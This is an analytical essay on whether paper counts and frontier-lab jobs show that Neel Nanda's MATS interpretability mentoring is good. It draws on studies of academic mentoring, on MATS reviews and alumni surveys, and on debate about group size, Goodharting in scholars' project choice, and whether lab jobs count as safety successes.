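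Thomas-Walters also asked whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the same job. If a frontier lab would have hired another strong interpretability researcher instead, a former scholar's appointment there adds less to the field than it appears to. Following up with rejected applicants can't answer this question. She suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done without the person they hired.

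Commenters objected that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's impact. A near-miss study measures the effect on borderline applicants, so it doesn't show how much the programme helped the best scholars. Thomas-Walters replied that the best scholars are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its biggest difference for borderline applicants. This disagreement matters a lot for assessing Nanda's mentoring, because the former scholars he singles out, such as Conmy and the two team leads at the AI Security Institute, were probably never close to being rejected.

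## Do papers and jobs show that the mentoring was good?

Even if Nanda's mentoring caused every paper on his list, it might not have been good mentoring. A good mentor leaves scholars able to choose and judge research on their own, does correct work with them, and treats them well enough that they want to stay in the field. Papers and jobs are direct evidence only that the scholars who have them stayed in the field.

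In a footnote to his recruiting post, Nanda says that his top priority is to help scholars do great research, and that publishing is "a bonus". On 80,000 Hours, he advised questioning a supervisor's students somewhere they could be candid, including about what they would change. He called it "a trap" if the supervisor has a great reputation but the students say bad things.

He had also heard of PhD supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more research out of them, which would lengthen the supervisors' publication lists. Nature (2025) reported that its survey had drawn attention to bullying and harassment in supervision, which a list of papers wouldn't reveal either.

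### Early results can favour the wrong mentor

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They faced the same problem as anyone judging Nanda's stream: strong mentors attract strong students. So they grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including field, citations and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The researchers took the prize as a sign that this mentor was already unusually skilled at choosing and presenting research, and included only the winner's students who had graduated before the prize.

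The future prizewinners' students and the other mentors' students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years the other mentors' students published more papers and averaged more citations (37 a year against 28), so ranking the mentors by their students' early papers would have put the future prizewinners lower. Then the future prizewinners' students overtook the others. After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues found that the future prizewinners' students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences.

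Nanda's first scholars had finished less than three years before he published his count in August 2025. Uzzi suggested in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while other scientists take longer to see the value of more controversial ideas. Machine learning moves faster than chemistry, so controversial work might win recognition sooner in Nanda's field, but three years could still be too early to see it.

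The study supports part of Nanda's theory of mentoring. Ma and colleagues think the successful students picked up tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem and frame a question. This is close to what Nanda calls research taste. But students did worse when their mentor had more students, which counts against large streams.

These are associations, and mentors who look alike on paper may still attract different students. Roberta Sinatra, who studies scientific careers using large datasets, told Chemistry World that the study also left out students who never published or who quit early. She asked whether prizewinning mentors might have more such students.

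### Large groups and the people who leave

Sinatra later worked on a study that did follow the people who left, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022). It combined an online family tree of scientists with publication records, covering 309,654 people in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. The researchers measured group size by how many students of the same mentor finished within five years of each other, then compared students from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest. They counted a student as having "survived" in academia if that student trained at least one student of their own within 25 years.

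In the 1990s, students from large groups had a 30% to 40% lower survival rate in academia. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives 1990 survival rates in physics of 61% for small groups and 33% for large ones. The journal version used more data and found a gap of 38% to 48% between the 1980s and 1995, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*.

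Xing and colleagues found that, among students who stayed in academia, those from large groups had more citations and trained more students of their own. But when the researchers also included students who had left, those from small groups had more citations on average in all three fields. So a large group can have an impressive list of former members even if its students did worse on average.

Xing and colleagues suspect that busy mentors give each student too little attention. In large groups, the students who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. That fits their explanation, but mentors may also choose to write more papers with students who already look strong.

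The worry about divided attention applies to Nanda's stream too, but the study's measure of survival fits it poorly. The study usually counts a scientist who leaves to do research at a company as a dropout. By that definition, most scholars who join frontier labs would be dropouts, although Nanda counts those jobs as successes. PhD students also depend on a supervisor for years, while a MATS scholar with an unhelpful mentor loses about three months and can then look for another.

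MATS scholars also have other people to turn to, and research on academic mentoring suggests that this helps. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists and found that PhD students benefited from having several supervisors. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied researchers with career-development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. They linked research mentors to publications and grants, but found that career and personal support more often came from other mentors. So Nanda doesn't have to provide every kind of help himself. But if the same pattern holds in MATS, a count of papers mostly reflects the help scholars get from research mentors, and not their career and personal support.

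Duration is another difference. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found among 18,856 researchers that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to later success than PhD mentors. That suggests a mentor can matter a lot to someone who already has research training, as some of Nanda's scholars do. But even a postdoctoral position normally lasts much longer than twelve weeks.

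### What a paper count leaves out

A paper gets into a top conference because reviewers find it convincing. They rarely rerun its experiments, and Nanda often doesn't read his scholars' code, so both could miss a bug. The permutation paper got into ICML even though it may have misidentified the algorithm it set out to explain.

Nanda teaches habits that should make papers more honest. He told 80,000 Hours that a key limitation belongs in the abstract, because many people read nothing else, and that experienced researchers think less of authors who hype their work. He also encourages scholars to spend a lot of time on presentation, including the tweet that announces the paper. Good presentation can help readers understand a paper, but it can also win attention for a result that is wrong.

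Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as one that changes the field. In MATS's records for summer 2024, scholars with an extension had a median of three publications and those without had a median of one, but mean citations were similar, at 37.8 and 33.0.

Reviewers' opinions of research plans don't predict publication either. MATS grades a plan that each scholar writes during the programme, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with later publication in three cohorts. The correlations were between −0.03 and +0.08, which means there was almost no relationship. The newest cohort had barely had time to publish, but the correlations were also near zero in the two older ones. If plan grades and publication both tracked research quality closely, they should correlate much more strongly.

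Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, mentors thought 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. If the mentors were right, most MATS scholars can publish at a top conference, so doing so doesn't show that a scholar is exceptional.

But mentors' ratings don't distinguish well between the four qualities they cover, which include research execution and knowledge of AI safety. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in ratings. A mentor who thinks highly of a scholar tends to give high marks for everything, so the ratings are a poor way to identify someone who writes good papers but has weak judgement.

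That combination is a particular risk in Nanda's stream. In the comments on the summer 2023 MATS review, one reader pointed out that scholars may do excellent work because a mentor gave them ready-made projects, without learning to form their own ideas. Nanda deliberately lets scholars rely on his research taste, so a good paper after twelve weeks may owe more to his judgement than to theirs. MATS staff replied there that some mentors put less emphasis on output and tell scholars to change direction often, so that they develop better taste. Those mentors' scholars might learn more while producing fewer papers.

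Another reader worried about what MATS was encouraging. A third of the summer's final projects were evaluations or demonstrations of AI behaviour, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. The reader saw a risk that scholars would choose projects with quick, visible results over more speculative ones. This would be Goodharting, which means pursuing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Kidd replied that projects which often "touch reality" offer the best chance of reducing catastrophic risk.

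Nanda's format adds to this pressure, because each pair has twelve weeks to write a paper. He told 80,000 Hours that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this because students have more freedom. A short project can still suit a beginner, who learns more from finishing something small than from getting lost in something ambitious. But a mentor who judged the programme by how many papers it produced would have little reason to let a promising scholar spend three months on an idea that might fail.

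Averages are also misleading if a few people do most of the good. A reader of the summer 2023 review guessed that the best one to three pieces of research and the best one to five scholars, out of 60, would account for most of the programme's impact. MATS staff found this plausible for the scholars. In a group of 50, the same share would be at most four people. If impact is that unequal, a mentor whose scholars wrote two important papers could have done more good than one whose scholars wrote thirty minor ones, and Nanda's average of 0.6 papers per scholar is weak evidence of how good his mentoring was.

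### When the research agenda changes

According to MATS, Nanda shifted from full reverse-engineering towards practical safety problems in mid-2024. Judging by the cohort sizes, about 27 of the 50 scholars in his 2025 count had reached the research phase before then. The count includes their papers even if he would no longer suggest the same projects.

Some of those papers have probably lost value. The permutation paper tried to work out a network's exact algorithm, and Nanda now doubts that researchers can do this for whole models. Others have kept more of their value. Nanda is less keen on sparse autoencoders than he was, but his scholars used them to find that models can internally represent whether they know about a person, and that finding would matter whichever tool they had used. A paper can also be useful because it shows where a method fails.

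The best reply on Nanda's behalf is that his scholars learned how to do research, which stays useful when they change topics. Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor's and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. This suggests that good mentoring can help students even when they work on other topics, although the students who worked more independently may have been more able to begin with.

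The clearest evidence that Nanda's scholars have learned to choose good problems would be the papers they later write without him, on their own questions. His total of more than 30 doesn't include those papers, because it covers only the MATS papers he supervised.

### Is a frontier-lab job a success?

Nanda counts seven former scholars at frontier labs, but people who worry about AI disagree about whether such jobs are a good outcome. For a careers fair, MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars which organisations interested them, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on Rocket and colleagues' review, a reader who works in AI policy argued that most scholars could do more good at government AI safety institutes, at independent evaluators or by starting something new. The reader wrote that frontier labs can already attract and pay for technical talent,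 while AI policy is badly neglected.

Nanda replied that he was obviously biased as a Google DeepMind employee. He agreed that it would be bad if scholars were joining teams that make models more capable, but he thought the labs' alignment teams did useful work, some of which requires direct access to the newest models. He also thought it extremely important that any company building artificial general intelligence have a world-class alignment team. He was sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding organisations, since they could learn more in an established team, especially about engineering. The policy reader answered that MATS chooses its mentors and scholars, so scholars' interest in the labs partly reflects MATS's own choices.

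Another reader questioned the scholars' motives. MATS staff had reported that mentors gave the median scholar eight out of ten for commitment to reducing AI risk, but the reader pointed out that many of those mentors worked at frontier labs or closely with them. Staff then reported that 63% of the scholars rated five or lower had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those rated six or higher. They thought lab mentors were probably both stricter and more likely to have less committed scholars. The reader found the second explanation much more likely. These figures don't separate out Nanda's scholars, but he is one of the lab mentors the dispute concerns.

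Job titles don't show whether someone's work helps safety. In an alumni survey, MATS listed three people who said they worked on AI capabilities. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that good safety research often makes models more useful as well, and that it should be judged by whether it advances safety more than general capabilities. To apply that standard, we would need to know what the seven did at the labs. The two former scholars who lead teams at the UK's AI Security Institute are easier to count as successes, because even the policy reader considered the institute a good place to work.

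### What scholars say, and who is missing

Nanda advises questioning a supervisor's students privately. That advice is hard to apply to him from outside, because his scholars have said little in public about what he is like to work with. Nanda himself relayed the praise from Conmy and Engels, and Bloom praised MATS as a whole.

Among MATS scholars more generally, one commented under the summer 2023 review that the programme had led them to focus on a few areas and had plausibly left them with a weaker grasp of the field's main research agendas. Another said in MATS's alumni survey that they were working as a postdoc on topics outside alignment and thinking about alignment in their spare time. A count of jobs in the field would leave that person out, although the mentoring may have been useful to them.

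Nanda's job figures cover nine of his 50 scholars. About 16 people were still in his stream around that time, which leaves at least 25 former scholars whose jobs he didn't report. Many may be finishing PhDs or doing safety research elsewhere, and some may have left the field. Those who were unhappy may keep quiet because they want a reference from Nanda or a job on his team.

Even less is public about the people who stop after the exploration phase. About 24 do so each round, so after three rounds they outnumber the 50 scholars Nanda counts. The favourable rating he reports for the phase is a median, so it doesn't show how the least satisfied participants felt.
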